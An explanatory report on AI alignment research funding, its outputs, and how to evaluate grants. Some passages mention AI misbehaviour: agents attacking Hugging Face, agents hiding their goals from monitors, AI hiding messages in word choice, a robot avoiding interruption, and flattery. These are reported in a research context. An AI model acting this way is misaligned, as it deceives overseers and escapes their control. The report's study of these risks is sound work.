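The AI Safety Fund changed administrators in 2025 but never formally closed. The Frontier Model Forum reports that the latest 11 grantees have received more than $5 million, which is around half of the money the fund is known to have raised. An earlier group of grantees had already received some of the rest, and the Forum will use what remains for narrowly defined projects on urgent bottlenecks. A researcher with a broad or long-term idea is therefore less likely to get money from the fund than in 2023.

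Philanthropic funding is also less steady than it looks. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next wave depends on two AI companies' stock market listings. She notes that Redwood Research, which investigated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, runs on a $36 million grant and receives funding from Coefficient Giving. That grant is about as large as all 60 Alignment Project awards combined. If the listings are delayed or disappoint investors, future calls could shrink just when the companies under study are also short of money for their own safety work.

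Funders can wait to announce a round until they have the money and staff to run it. They could also name a second organisation in each grant agreement to take over payments and supervision if they close. For researchers, the safest course is to plan each grant as though it were the last, with a result worth publishing by the end of the first year. That protects them if a round is cancelled, but it also discourages the long theoretical projects that the Alignment Project was set up to attract.

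## What the funded projects have produced

A grant for alignment research can lead to papers and code, methods that other researchers use, newcomers who stay in the field, or a new organisation. Papers are the easiest to trace, because researchers usually thank their funders in them. The other results take longer to appear, and often nobody records them.

The first round of grants, in 2015, has had the longest time to produce results. The Future of Life Institute expected most of its 37 projects to start by September of that year and planned to fund them for up to three years. By October 2026, the Alignment Project's grantees had been working for less than a year.

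### The 2015 round after a year and a half

The Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* (2017) says that the grantees published 43 peer-reviewed papers and organised or attended 87 workshops. The grants paid for 15 workshops and five academic courses.

The report lists 42 entries, of which seven are workshop papers and another seven name no journal, conference or workshop. Those without a named venue include an Oxford technical report and a working paper on logical induction, a way to assign probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Elsewhere in the report the institute writes of "over 40 academic publications", which is safer than counting all 42 as papers.

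The list names 18 of the 37 grant recipients. A missing name doesn't mean that a project failed, since some grants paid for events and most projects had another year or two of funding to come. For the same reason, dividing the $7.1 million in the annual report by 43 gives a cost per paper, $165,000, that is too high. (The institute's page on the programme puts the total at $6.5 million.)

The table compares some of the plans in the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* with what the annual report shows.

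| Grant recipient | Plan | Output by the end of 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Benya Fallenstein | Simple models and mathematical foundations for well-behaved AI | Six papers, four of them with no publication venue |
| Bas Steunebrink | A method for guiding the growth of self-improving AI | Three conference papers |
| Seth Baum | A quantitative model of how people might build superintelligent AI | Two workshop papers on how AI could become dangerous |
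| Ramana Kumar | Software for AI that reasons about changes to its own code | None listed |
| Moshe Vardi | A one-day summit on AI and jobs | Summit planned for spring 2017 |

Kumar and Steunebrink took opposite approaches to ensuring that an AI that can rewrite its own code makes only changes that keep it safe. Kumar's project required the AI to prove that a change was safe before making it. But Kurt Gödel proved that no sufficiently strong proof system can prove its own consistency. An inconsistent system could prove any action safe, so the AI cannot show that whatever its successor proves safe really is safe. Researchers had found partial solutions in theory, and Kumar wanted to test them in software.

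Steunebrink's group, at the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, thought that such proofs assumed too much about the world to be useful. It proposed that the AI make very small, reversible changes and keep only those that experience supported. This avoids Gödel's problem, but a harmful change could pass every test if the harm appeared only in rare situations. A funder learns more by backing both groups than by backing only one, provided that someone later compares the results.

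Other papers were less closely related to safety. Stefano Ermon's group, which had four entries, published a paper on the Fourier analysis of hash functions, a technique for calculating with probabilities. The institute said the method could help researchers give formal guarantees about accuracy. That may be true, but the paper would have fitted equally well in a general machine learning programme.

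### Learning what a person wants

One paper on the list, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), is especially useful for tracing influence because later researchers built on it directly. Its acknowledgements name the Future of Life Institute and four other funders.

In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a robot watches a person and works out what she wants. If she makes coffee every morning, the robot infers that she values coffee. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two problems with this. The robot could end up wanting coffee for itself, and a person who makes coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor teacher, because she never shows the robot where the spare coffee is or what happens if the pot stays on the heat too long.

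They therefore described the task as a game for a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the human's preferences, but only the human knows them. This gives the human a reason to teach the robot and the robot a reason to learn, without either behavior being programmed in.

In the paper's example, the players make paperclips and staples. The human goes first and can make two items. The robot can then make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. The human values a paperclip at 49p and a staple at 51p. If she ignores the robot, she will make two staples, worth £1.02. The robot learns only that she prefers staples, and since it knew nothing about her preferences beforehand, its best estimate is that she values a staple at 75p. It makes 90 staples, worth £45.90 to her.

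If she makes one of each instead, she gets £1, but the robot concludes that she values the two about equally. It then makes 50 of each, worth £50, so she gains £4.10 by giving up 2p.

The example shows that an expert demonstration is not always the best way to teach the robot. In the best strategy, she makes one of each whenever a paperclip is worth between 41/92 and 51/92 of a pound to her (roughly 45p to 55p). At the lower limit, a staple is worth 51/92 of a pound, and the total is exactly £51 whether she makes two staples and the robot makes 90, or she makes one of each and the robot makes 50 of each.

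Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that these games are much easier to solve than cooperative games in general. When several players have private information, the best plan can depend on everything each player has seen. Here only the human's preferences are private, so the robot needs to know only the state of the world and how likely each set of preferences is. A game with 100 possible states and ten possible sets of preferences has 1,000 combinations to consider, and large games are still hard to solve.

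They then simulated a robot that had to find its way around a grid where some squares were worth more than others. An "expert" teacher went straight to the best square and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. A teacher who took the robot's learning into account visited both good areas. The simulation covered 500 random sets of preferences, and the robot did better with the second teacher on every measure.

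The robot learned best when it expected its teacher to make some mistakes. It could learn nothing from the teacher's route if it expected random movement. If it expected perfection, it couldn't distinguish between the many different preferences that would have produced the same route. Both teachers were computer programs, so the experiment doesn't show that people would teach this way.

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) used a faster method to solve larger versions of the game, including one in which a person and a robot cook together. The person sometimes waits instead of picking up an ingredient, because an early choice could mislead the robot about which recipe she has in mind. Even with this method, value alignment in the real world was "still far" off. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) cites the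 game as the formulation of the alignment problem but studies a different situation, in which the robot recommends an action and the person decides.

The paper therefore remained influential for at least eight years, mainly as a precise statement of a problem. That is a good result for part of one grant, though far short of a method that a company uses to train its products.

### Interruptions, limits and bad habits

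Other papers from the 2015 round also contain ideas simple enough to test. If an operator stops a cleaning robot whenever it approaches the stairs, a robot that learns from rewards may start avoiding the operator because the interruptions reduce its reward. In a paper that the Future of Life Institute lists under Nick Bostrom's grant, Stuart Armstrong and Laurent Orseau described how to make a learning system disregard interruptions in its training data. The paper was a collaboration with the AI developer Google DeepMind, though that doesn't mean the company built the method into anything.

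Jessica Taylor's "quantilizers", which the institute lists under Fallenstein's grant, limit how hard a system tries to get a high score. A system that always took the highest-scoring action might choose a disastrous one every time. A quantilizer instead chooses at random from, for example, the best-scoring 10% of the actions a person might take. If people would take a disastrous action once in 10,000 times, the quantilizer will take one at most once in 1,000, even if every such action falls in the top 10%.

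The system performs worse because it often passes over the best action. The guarantee also depends on how often people would do something disastrous, which is hard to measure for tasks that people can't do.

Owain Evans and his co-authors tried to infer people's preferences from their behaviour, even when they make mistakes. If someone walks to a café and finds it closed, an observer who assumes that people always act perfectly will conclude that she wanted to visit a closed café. Their model instead allows for false beliefs and inconsistent behaviour. The same problem arises when developers train AI systems on ratings from tired or hurried people.

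### People and organisations

The institute counts papers, workshops and articles in its annual report, but not people who entered the field. The grants were small, so each one probably supported few people. In its 2017 review, Open Philanthropy was surprised that many three-year projects had budgets averaging about $60,000 a year, less than it would expect a single graduate student to cost.

A small grant went to AI Impacts, which studies when advanced AI might arrive. Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, reported $49,310 from the 2015 round and $8,700 from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Together the grants would pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016, with a little left for workshops and the website. The researcher was to compare the brain's computing power with that of supercomputers and look for sudden jumps in the history of other technologies. AI Impacts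 publishes its findings as articles for a general audience, so none of this work appears in the institute's list of papers.

A few people named in 2015 and 2016 were also involved in later calls. Jan Leike, who co-wrote one of the papers from Fallenstein's grant, contributed to the 2023 announcement of OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants. Paul Christiano, who received a grant to study how people could supervise increasingly powerful AI, has no entry in the 2016 list of papers, but he later helped run the AI Alignment Prize and worked at the Alignment Research Center when it held its own contest. Evans was still advising other alignment researchers in 2026.

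Those three are easy to find because they became well known, so they are weak evidence about the typical grantee. A fair test would check how many members of all 37 teams were still working on safety five years later. The funders could do this with a few weeks' work.

Workshops probably brought in more people than individual papers did. Jacob Steinhardt used money from the round to organise a 2016 workshop at a leading machine learning conference. Open Philanthropy, which disclosed that Steinhardt was one of its advisers, thought the workshop had helped build the field. It judged four of the 37 projects particularly likely to help the field grow, though it had not evaluated them in depth.

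The clearest attempt to found an organisation was a $1.5 million award, about a fifth of the round's money, for a research centre. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*, the universities of Oxford and Cambridge would run the centre, which would study the long-term effects of AI and possible policy responses. The institute's 2016 annual report describes research by Bostrom, who had spoken for the planned centre, but does not name a new centre. The money may have expanded existing groups instead of creating a separate organisation, which could have been a good use of it.

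### Why later grants are harder to follow

A paper's acknowledgements are the most direct evidence of what a grant has paid for, but they vary greatly in detail. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave a contract number for some of their American defence funding but named the Future of Life Institute without a grant number. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) gives a project number for its German Research Foundation money but acknowledges Open Philanthropy without naming a grant or a call. A reader can't tell whether the Open Philanthropy money came from the 2025 request for proposals, an invited grant or some earlier programme.

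*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) is even harder to attribute. It acknowledges Coefficient Giving for supporting Geodesic Research, a research organisation, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) for access to a supercomputer in Bristol. OpenAI and Anthropic provided credits for using their models. All four have supported open calls, but the acknowledgements don't mention a call. The paper would be counted four times if each of them included it in its results.

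This makes OpenAI's 2023 call hard to trace too. Its one-year grants should have ended by about spring 2025, and OpenAI expected grantees to publish. But an acknowledgment of OpenAI in a paper may refer to model credits instead of a grant. The National Science Foundation's 11 projects should be easier to follow because the agency numbers its awards. Private funders could do the same at almost no cost by giving every grant a public number and asking grantees to cite it.

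The Frontier Model Forum has published project titles for the AI Safety Fund's latest 11 grants, and these indicate what kind of output to expect. Five of the titles describe benchmarks or evaluations. Nemesys Insights, for instance, will build a test involving industrial control systems and study how much AI improves people's performance. Morgan State University will compare cybersecurity work by people with and without AI tools. Apollo Research will build monitors for AI agents that hide what they are trying to do. The monitors are "black box", meaning they use only what an agent writes and does, not its internal calculations.

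The 11 grantees have received an average of more than $450,000. For many of these projects, a test that others adopt would be more valuable than a well-cited paper, but a search of academic acknowledgements would not find such a test. The Forum's members build the AI systems under study and could report whether they use the tests.

The age of the grants also limits what anyone can expect to find.

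| Grants | Probable start | Length | Expected end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, first round | September 2015 | Up to 3 years | By about September 2018 |
| OpenAI, one-year grants | About April 2024 | 1 year | About April 2025 |
| Alignment Project, a six-month project | By March 2026 | 6 months | By September 2026 |
| Alignment Project, a two-year project | By March 2026 | 2 years | By March 2028 |

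Only the shortest Alignment Project grants should have ended by October 2026. Peer review takes months, so the first results will mostly be preprints.

### A first paper that thanks the Alignment Project

At least one such preprint, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), appeared in September 2026. It thanks both the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving. Five of its six authors work at Arcadia Impact and the other works at Resolution.

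Developers first train a language model to predict a huge amount of text, and later fine-tune it on examples of good behaviour, which can't cover every situation. Alignment midtraining adds a stage in between, in which the model reads many documents about the principles it should follow. Developers hope it will then apply those principles in situations the examples don't cover.

Baines and colleagues tested this in an invented world where a model decides which of several ships to send on a trading run. One set of documents described dispatchers who follow a charter of seven rules, and another described dispatchers who maximise profit. The researchers midtrained each model on one set, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the rules and the profit motive led to the same choice. They then tested each model on cases where the two led to different ships.

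Midtraining worked well with these ambiguous examples. A model midtrained on text about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and one midtrained on text about profit chose the more profitable ship 92% of the time.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with ones that clearly favoured the opposite motive. The first model then followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the second chose profit only 46% of the time. The midtraining documents contained 190 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. The conflicting examples contained 45,000 or 80,000 tokens (the paper gives both figures), so the documents were at least 2,000 times as long. Greatly increasing the midtraining text, up to a billion tokens in some tests, changed the models' behaviour less than changing the examples did.

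The model now usually broke the charter's rules, but a developer who checked it only through ordinary conversation could easily have missed the problem. When it was asked about the charter, its answers still showed knowledge of the rules and expressed a preference for them over profit about as often as before.

The researchers also left two of the seven rules out of the fine-tuning examples, this time using only examples that clearly favoured the charter. Midtraining on the charter raised the largest model's compliance with those two rules from 19% to 53%, and a smaller model's from 26% to 37%. The gains shrank when the midtraining documents described the two rules without showing anyone following them, which matters because the method is most useful for situations that nobody can demonstrate.

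Results were weaker again when the researchers replaced fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its choices. Without written reasoning, the gain from midtraining on the charter fell from 34% to 8%. A version that reasoned in writing sometimes quoted the charter and then chose profit anyway.

These findings have clear limits. The world was fictional, the models were smaller than the leading ones, and the fine-tuning was much simpler than a company's. Baines and colleagues warn that their methods probably differ from those of frontier developers, who publish few details. The 2% of conflicting examples also all pointed the same way, whereas mistakes by human raters might partly cancel out. But the effect of midtraining also weakened when the researchers tried a mixture in which 10% of examples favoured the charter, 10% favoured profit and the rest were ambiguous.

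Outside funding should produce results like this one, which challenges a method that developers have an interest in believing works. A company could repeat the main experiment on its own models by adding a small number of conflicting examples, but no company has said publicly whether it has done so.

### Projects still under way

The UK AI Security Institute gave more detail on three of the 60 winning projects when it announced the awards, but it described only what the researchers planned to do.

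LawZero's project, Scientist AI, aims to build a system that explains the world without pursuing goals of its own. One part tracks where each piece of text on the web came from and how trustworthy it is. If a shop claims on its website that a supplement cures colds, for example, the system should learn that the shop makes this claim, not that the supplement works. LawZero hopes this will also stop the system from copying bad behaviour from human writing.

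In another part of LawZero's work, one component proposes hypotheses and a second checks them. They communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning, and LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible. An AI could still hide messages in its choice of words, a worry raised in the contest on eliciting latent knowledge, so LawZero will need to show that the readable text contains the reasoning that determines the answer. A good test would be to plant false hypotheses and measure whether people who read the exchange catch more of them than people who don't.

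The economists Bergemann and Morris are studying how an AI system changes as it adapts to its users. An assistant that remembers which answers a user liked can become more helpful, but it can also learn to flatter. If it forgets everything after each conversation, it can't learn to flatter that user, but the user has to explain the same needs every time. They aim to describe such trade-offs mathematically.

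Their work on "memory design" relies on the fact that an AI, unlike a person, can be made to forget something on purpose. Someone selling a secret can't let a buyer inspect it first, because the buyer would then know it without paying. An AI buyer could inspect the secret, decide whether it was worth the price, and delete it if not. The same idea might help with control, for instance if an AI that checks another's work forgets each case before it can build a relationship with the system it is checking. But a checker that forgets will also miss patterns that develop slowly over many cases, and the theory would have to include a way to judge when that loss is worth accepting.

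Silverstein and Ganguli, at Stanford, want to make the outcome of training easier to predict. An optimiser is the procedure that adjusts a model during training to reduce its errors. Most optimisers behave roughly like a ball rolling downhill with friction, which settles in a valley that is hard to predict. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca had already developed an alternative, Energy Conserving Descent, which behaves more like a ball without friction. The ball keeps moving but slows down where errors are low, and the chance of finding it in any given place follows a known formula.

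The researchers will test the method at a meaningful scale, then study whether they can steer training towards complex, aligned solutions and away from simpler, misaligned ones. Steering is the hardest step, because a formula for where training is likely to end does not identify which of those end points are safe. Even if the mathematics succeeds completely, they could still need someone else's method for recognising an aligned model.

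Coefficient Giving's grants are at a similar stage. The University of Waterloo announced a two-year grant of $412,500 in *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025), so the work should end around December 2027. The announcement does not say which call, if any, led to the grant.

Poupart and Ganapathi are studying "orchestrators", AI systems that assign work to other AI agents. An insurer might use one to coordinate agents that assess risks, answer customers and approve claims. The team will collect examples of safe and unsafe behaviour, learn rules from them and use the rules to train the orchestrator. This could help where nobody can write the rules in advance, such as when an innocent question would reveal a customer's medical history. The announcement does not say how the team will check whether the learned rules hold in situations unlike the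 examples. Baines and colleagues' results suggest this is well worth testing.

### Official use and failed projects

The closest thing to official use of the 2015 round involves a government call for proposals rather than a research finding. Open Philanthropy understood that Stuart Russell, one of the grantees, had urged the US National Science Foundation to include wording similar to the institute's call in its own call for research on AI systems that monitor and assess themselves. If the agency included it, the round may have helped direct public money, though Open Philanthropy was not sure that the agency had contacted Russell because of the round.

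Failed projects are harder to find than successful ones. The Future of Life Institute's annual report describes only accomplishments. Open Philanthropy did not name the two disappointing projects it had helped fund, because it wanted to speak frankly without harming anyone's reputation.

That is fair to the grantees, but other researchers can't learn what went wrong. If a team spent two years on an unsuccessful way to prove self-modifying AI safe, reporting why it failed could keep another team from repeating the work. AISI will receive a final report from each of its 60 projects, including those that reach no publishable result. It could ask every team for a page on what did not work and publish the pages together, without names if necessary.

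## How much of the result can be credited to the grants

A call's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if the funder had kept its money. Even a complete record of the projects' papers, tests and failures would not show this difference, because each team either got the grant or did not, and nobody can observe the other outcome.

### What a list of papers leaves out

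A strong team that fails to win one grant can often find another. If ten teams each write four papers with their grants, and seven of them would have written the same papers with someone else's money, the call is responsible for only 12 of the 40 papers. The other seven grants may still have helped by freeing other funders' money for someone else, but a list of papers doesn't show whether that happened.

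Shared funding makes credit harder to assign. The 2016 paper on learning a person's preferences had five funders. Giving each a fifth of the credit avoids counting the paper five times but may still be wrong. If any four funders would have been enough, the paper would have appeared even if one had given nothing. If the work needed all five, each could truthfully say that the paper depended on its money.

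OpenAI gave the Alignment Project £5.6 million, about a fifth of its money and enough for about 12 grants at £450,000 a project. If the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used the money for extra projects, OpenAI's contribution is the results of the 12 or so projects that would otherwise not have been funded, rather than a fifth of every result.

Counting papers also doesn't measure safety. Baines and colleagues' findings on alignment midtraining make AI systems safer only if they lead a developer to change how it trains its models, but the paper adds to the count either way.

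### Just above and just below the line

Researchers in other fields have a good way to estimate what would have happened without a grant, called a regression discontinuity design. It compares applicants who narrowly won funding with those who narrowly missed it. Many funders rank proposals and fund them from the top until the money runs out. The last winner and the first loser may be a fraction of a point apart, and a different reviewer could have reversed them. After some years, a large programme has hundreds of people on each side of the line who looked about equally promising when they applied. If the two groups' careers then differ, the grant is the likely cause.

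*The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) studied all applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) for standard research grants from 1980 to 2000. A grant of roughly $1.7 million led to only one more publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%. Those figures imply that a researcher would have published about 14 papers without the grant. A funder that credited all 15 to the grant would report a cost of about $110,000 per paper, although the one extra paper cost $1.7 million.

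Jacob and Lefgren think this small effect fits a competitive market for research money, in which people who lose one grant turn to another source. If so, the 7% mostly measures the effect of NIH money relative to other money, and it understates the effect of research funding as a whole.

*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) tracked the careers and papers of applicants to a Dutch programme that gives recent PhDs €250,000 and applies a strict cutoff. Of the applicants just above the cutoff, 26% later won a mid-career grant, compared with 10% of those just below it. After eight years the narrow winners had collected about €180,000 more in later grants, and they were more likely to become full professors (28% against 19%). The early grant helped their careers but had no measurable effect on how many papers they published or how often they were cited.

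Some of the narrow losers had stopped trying. Only 40% of them applied for the mid-career grant, against 59% of the narrow winners, and Bol and colleagues found that the difference was not explained by people leaving academia or the country. A quarter of the losers who applied won. If 59% of the losers had applied, with the same success rate, about 15% of all the losers would have won, which would close a little under a third of the gap with the winners. The rest could be due to reviewers counting the earlier grant in an applicant's favour, or to winners having more time and money to prepare a good proposal.

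American data seem at first to show that rejection can help. Among junior scientists who applied to NIH between 1990 and 2005, 561 narrowly won a grant and 623 narrowly missed one. A near miss raised the chance of disappearing from the NIH system by about 13 percentage points over ten years. But the scientists who narrowly missed and stayed published as many papers as the narrow winners, and in the first five years 16.1% of their papers were among the 5% most cited in their field, against 13.3% for the winners.

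The Research on Research Institute (RoRI), which studies how funders work, has since tested both effects on more than 100,000 applications to six funders in four countries. According to RoRI's *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science*, early winners did go on to win more, largely because they applied more often and not because reviewers favoured them. The effect was small near the funding cutoff, where about 20% of narrow winners won a later grant, compared with 18% of near misses. RoRI thinks the apparent benefits of rejection are probably an illusion, because people who miss out are more likely to apply again if their research has gone well in the meantime.

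An alignment funder could easily make the same mistake by comparing its grantees only with rejected applicants who still publish on alignment. Those are the most successful or persistent of the rejected, so a useful grant could look worthless. The funder needs to follow all applicants, including those who left the field.

These results are also a limited guide to alignment. They apply to applicants near the funding cutoff, so they don't show what a grant does for an outstanding applicant. More importantly, most NIH applicants would have done medical research with or without the grant, whereas the Alignment Project set out to attract people from other fields. An economist may write six papers in three years with or without a grant. If the grant leads her to write two of them about alignment instead of economics, alignment gains two papers while her total stays the same. The effect on alignment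 work could therefore be much larger than 7%, and an evaluator who counted all her papers would miss it.

### Sixty grants and 41 rejections

The 41 shortlisted teams that did not win a grant from the Alignment Project are an obvious comparison group for the teams that did. But the groups are so small that the comparison would reveal only a large effect.

Evaluators usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. They measure the effect in standard deviations, a standard deviation being roughly how far a typical team is from the average. Under these conventions, the smallest difference that the comparison could reliably detect is about

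2.8 × √(1/60 + 1/41) = 0.57 standard deviations.

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, the threshold for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84, the extra margin that gives an 80% chance of exceeding that threshold.

Suppose shortlisted teams publish an average of six alignment papers in three years, with a standard deviation of four. The grant would then have to add about 2.3 papers per team. If output followed a bell curve, the average funded team would publish more papers than about 72% of the unfunded teams.

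A smaller effect of 0.2 standard deviations, or less than one paper per team, would reach statistical significance only about one time in six. An estimate has to be about 0.4 to be significant, so an evaluation that did detect the effect would report it as at least twice its true size. Effects on yes-or-no outcomes are no easier to detect. If the grants raised later success by 16 percentage points, as in the Dutch programme, the comparison would probably miss it, because it could reliably detect only a gap of about 22 points or more.

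| Comparison | Group sizes | Smallest difference it can reliably detect |
|---|---|---|
| Finalists closest to the line | 20 and 20 | 0.89 standard deviations |
| All finalists | 60 and 41 | 0.57 |
| Grantees and first-stage rejections | 60 and 700 | 0.38 |
| Finalists from four similar rounds | 240 and 164 | 0.28 |

Adding the 700 first-stage rejections makes the test more sensitive but less fair, since many of those applicants had weaker proposals or track records. Even among the finalists, those who were funded differ from those who weren't in more than money, because the panel tried to pick the best. How much this matters depends on how well panels predict success. Li and Agha found that, among funded NIH grants, those with worse scores produced fewer high-impact papers and patents. But *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* reports that scores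 explained only about 1% of the variation in productivity among well-rated applications.

Both findings can be true, because a tendency can be real but very weak. If the Alignment Project's panel predicted results equally poorly and chose strictly by score, the funded teams should come out about 0.16 standard deviations ahead even if the grants had no effect. That lead is small compared with 0.57, but it is not small compared with the effect a grant might have.

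The usual remedy is to compare only the proposals just above and below the funding cutoff. This makes any effect of the grants harder to detect. The Alignment Project also may not have a single cutoff, because each funder could use its own criteria. For example, a team funded from the money reserved for Canada could have won with a lower score than a team rejected elsewhere. An evaluator would need to know which funders considered each proposal and how each scored it.

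The comparison would also leave out some of the call's effects. All 101 teams had a month of expert help with their plans. If a game theorist discovered the field through the call, was rejected at the final stage and kept working on the problem, the call did what it was meant to do, but her later papers would make the grants look less effective in the comparison.

Other funders have worked with groups about this small. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* (Saygitov, 2014) compared winners and losers of a Russian competition in medicine. At one level, 24 of 149 applicants won, and at a higher level, 22 of 41 did. By the formula above, the study could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.62 standard deviations at the first level and 0.88 at the second. With so few winners, it made sense for Saygitov to look at similar studies from other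 countries too, but their results varied considerably. For instance, grants from Chile's national research fund increased the number of papers but not their quality.

### Evaluations by the funders themselves

When an Alignment Project grant ends, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) will review the team's final report to check whether the team delivered everything it had agreed to. This is a reasonable way to account for public money, but it doesn't measure the effect of the grant, because a team can pass by delivering papers it would have written anyway. Rejected teams don't write reports, so AISI will have nothing to compare the funded teams' reports with.

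Open Philanthropy came closer in its 2017 review of the Future of Life Institute's first round. It looked separately at the eight or so projects that its own money had added, rather than claiming a share of every project. It also tried to work out what its people had changed. One colleague had helped redesign budgets to fit the call's three-year format, and Open Philanthropy thought about ten projects would probably have lost some of their value without this help.

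These were the right questions, but the funder was judging its own usefulness. The answers came from people who had taken part, and Open Philanthropy did not compare the eight projects with similar ones that remained below the funding cutoff. Its report that two of the eight had disappointed makes its other judgments more believable, but an outside evaluator with access to the same files would have been more convincing.

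Surveys of grantees have a similar weakness, because a researcher who hopes for another grant is unlikely to say that the last one made no difference. It would be better to ask all applicants, before the decision, what they will do if they don't get the grant.

### Work that speeds up AI or helps a company's image

The same kind of comparison applies to any harm a grant does. One worry is that alignment research makes AI systems more capable and so brings forward the dangers it is meant to reduce. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which alignment researchers helped to develop, also made language models much more useful as commercial products.

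Silverstein and Ganguli's project at Stanford could have this kind of double effect. According to the UK AI Security Institute, the team will test whether its change to transformers can "speed up convergence and improve performance". If the change works, a developer could use it to train a better model for the same money, even if nobody learns to steer training towards safer models.

Defenders of such grants can reply that alignment is a much smaller field. If 5,000 people worked on making AI more capable and 500 on alignment, a grant for ten people whose results helped both equally would add 0.1% to capabilities work and 1% to alignment work. With these invented numbers, capabilities would gain more in percentage terms only if they received more than about 91% of the benefit. Developers might also have found the faster training method themselves a few months later.

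This reply is fairly good, but it assumes that the benefit of a 1% gain for alignment outweighs the harm from a 0.1% gain for capabilities. Someone who thinks time is the scarcest resource may not accept that. To be consistent, funders also can't assume that developers would soon have made the capability gains anyway while taking full credit for every safety result. In its 2017 review, Open Philanthropy thought it possible, though unlikely, that Dario Amodei's work on the review panel had kept money from projects that would have damaged the field.

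The other worry is that a developer that gives £5.6 million appears in government announcements as a partner in AI safety, which could lead officials to conclude that the companies have the problem under control and delay regulation. The harm from that delay could easily outweigh the value of 12 extra projects.

A company's motives do not affect whether a theorem is true, and the paper by Baines and colleagues, which thanks the Alignment Project, is hardly good publicity for AI developers. These points address doubts about the research, but not whether the funding wins political goodwill. Testing that would require looking at what officials do, such as whether ministers mention the programme when they argue against stricter rules.

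### The records an evaluator would need

The cheapest useful step would be to ask the 41 unsuccessful finalists what became of their projects. If 25 had gone ahead at nearly full size, a similar share of the 60 winners would probably have done so without the grants, and only about four in ten of the winning projects could be fully credited to the grants. If most of the 41 had dropped their projects, AISI would have good evidence that its money mattered. With 41 answers, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points either way, which is wide but much better than having no estimate.

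For a proper comparison, an evaluator would also need to know each finalist's panel scores, who funded the team, how much it received, and what other grants it won later. The outcomes should include time spent on alignment and tests or methods that developers adopted, as well as papers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is well placed to collect this information because it asked every applicant for a link to an ORCID, Google Scholar or LinkedIn profile. An evaluator could use the ORCID and Google Scholar profiles to see what applicants published before and after the call, without sending a questionnaire.

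Adjusting for earlier publications would also make the comparison more sensitive. If they explained half of the variation in later output, the smallest detectable difference would fall from 0.57 to about 0.40 standard deviations. Combining several funders' rounds would help further, provided the funders recorded the same information.

Rejected applicants may not want their scores made public, so alignment funders could publish only totals for each group and let an independent team analyse the rest of the data on a secure platform. RoRI analysed its 100,000 applications on a platform of this kind, which lets funders share data confidentially.

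Vincent Traag, who led the RoRI study, also wants funders to tell near misses how close they came and encourage them to try again. For the Alignment Project, this would make the comparison slightly less clear, since more of the rejected teams might carry on. It would still be worth doing, because each of those 41 teams has an alignment project that experts have already spent a month improving.
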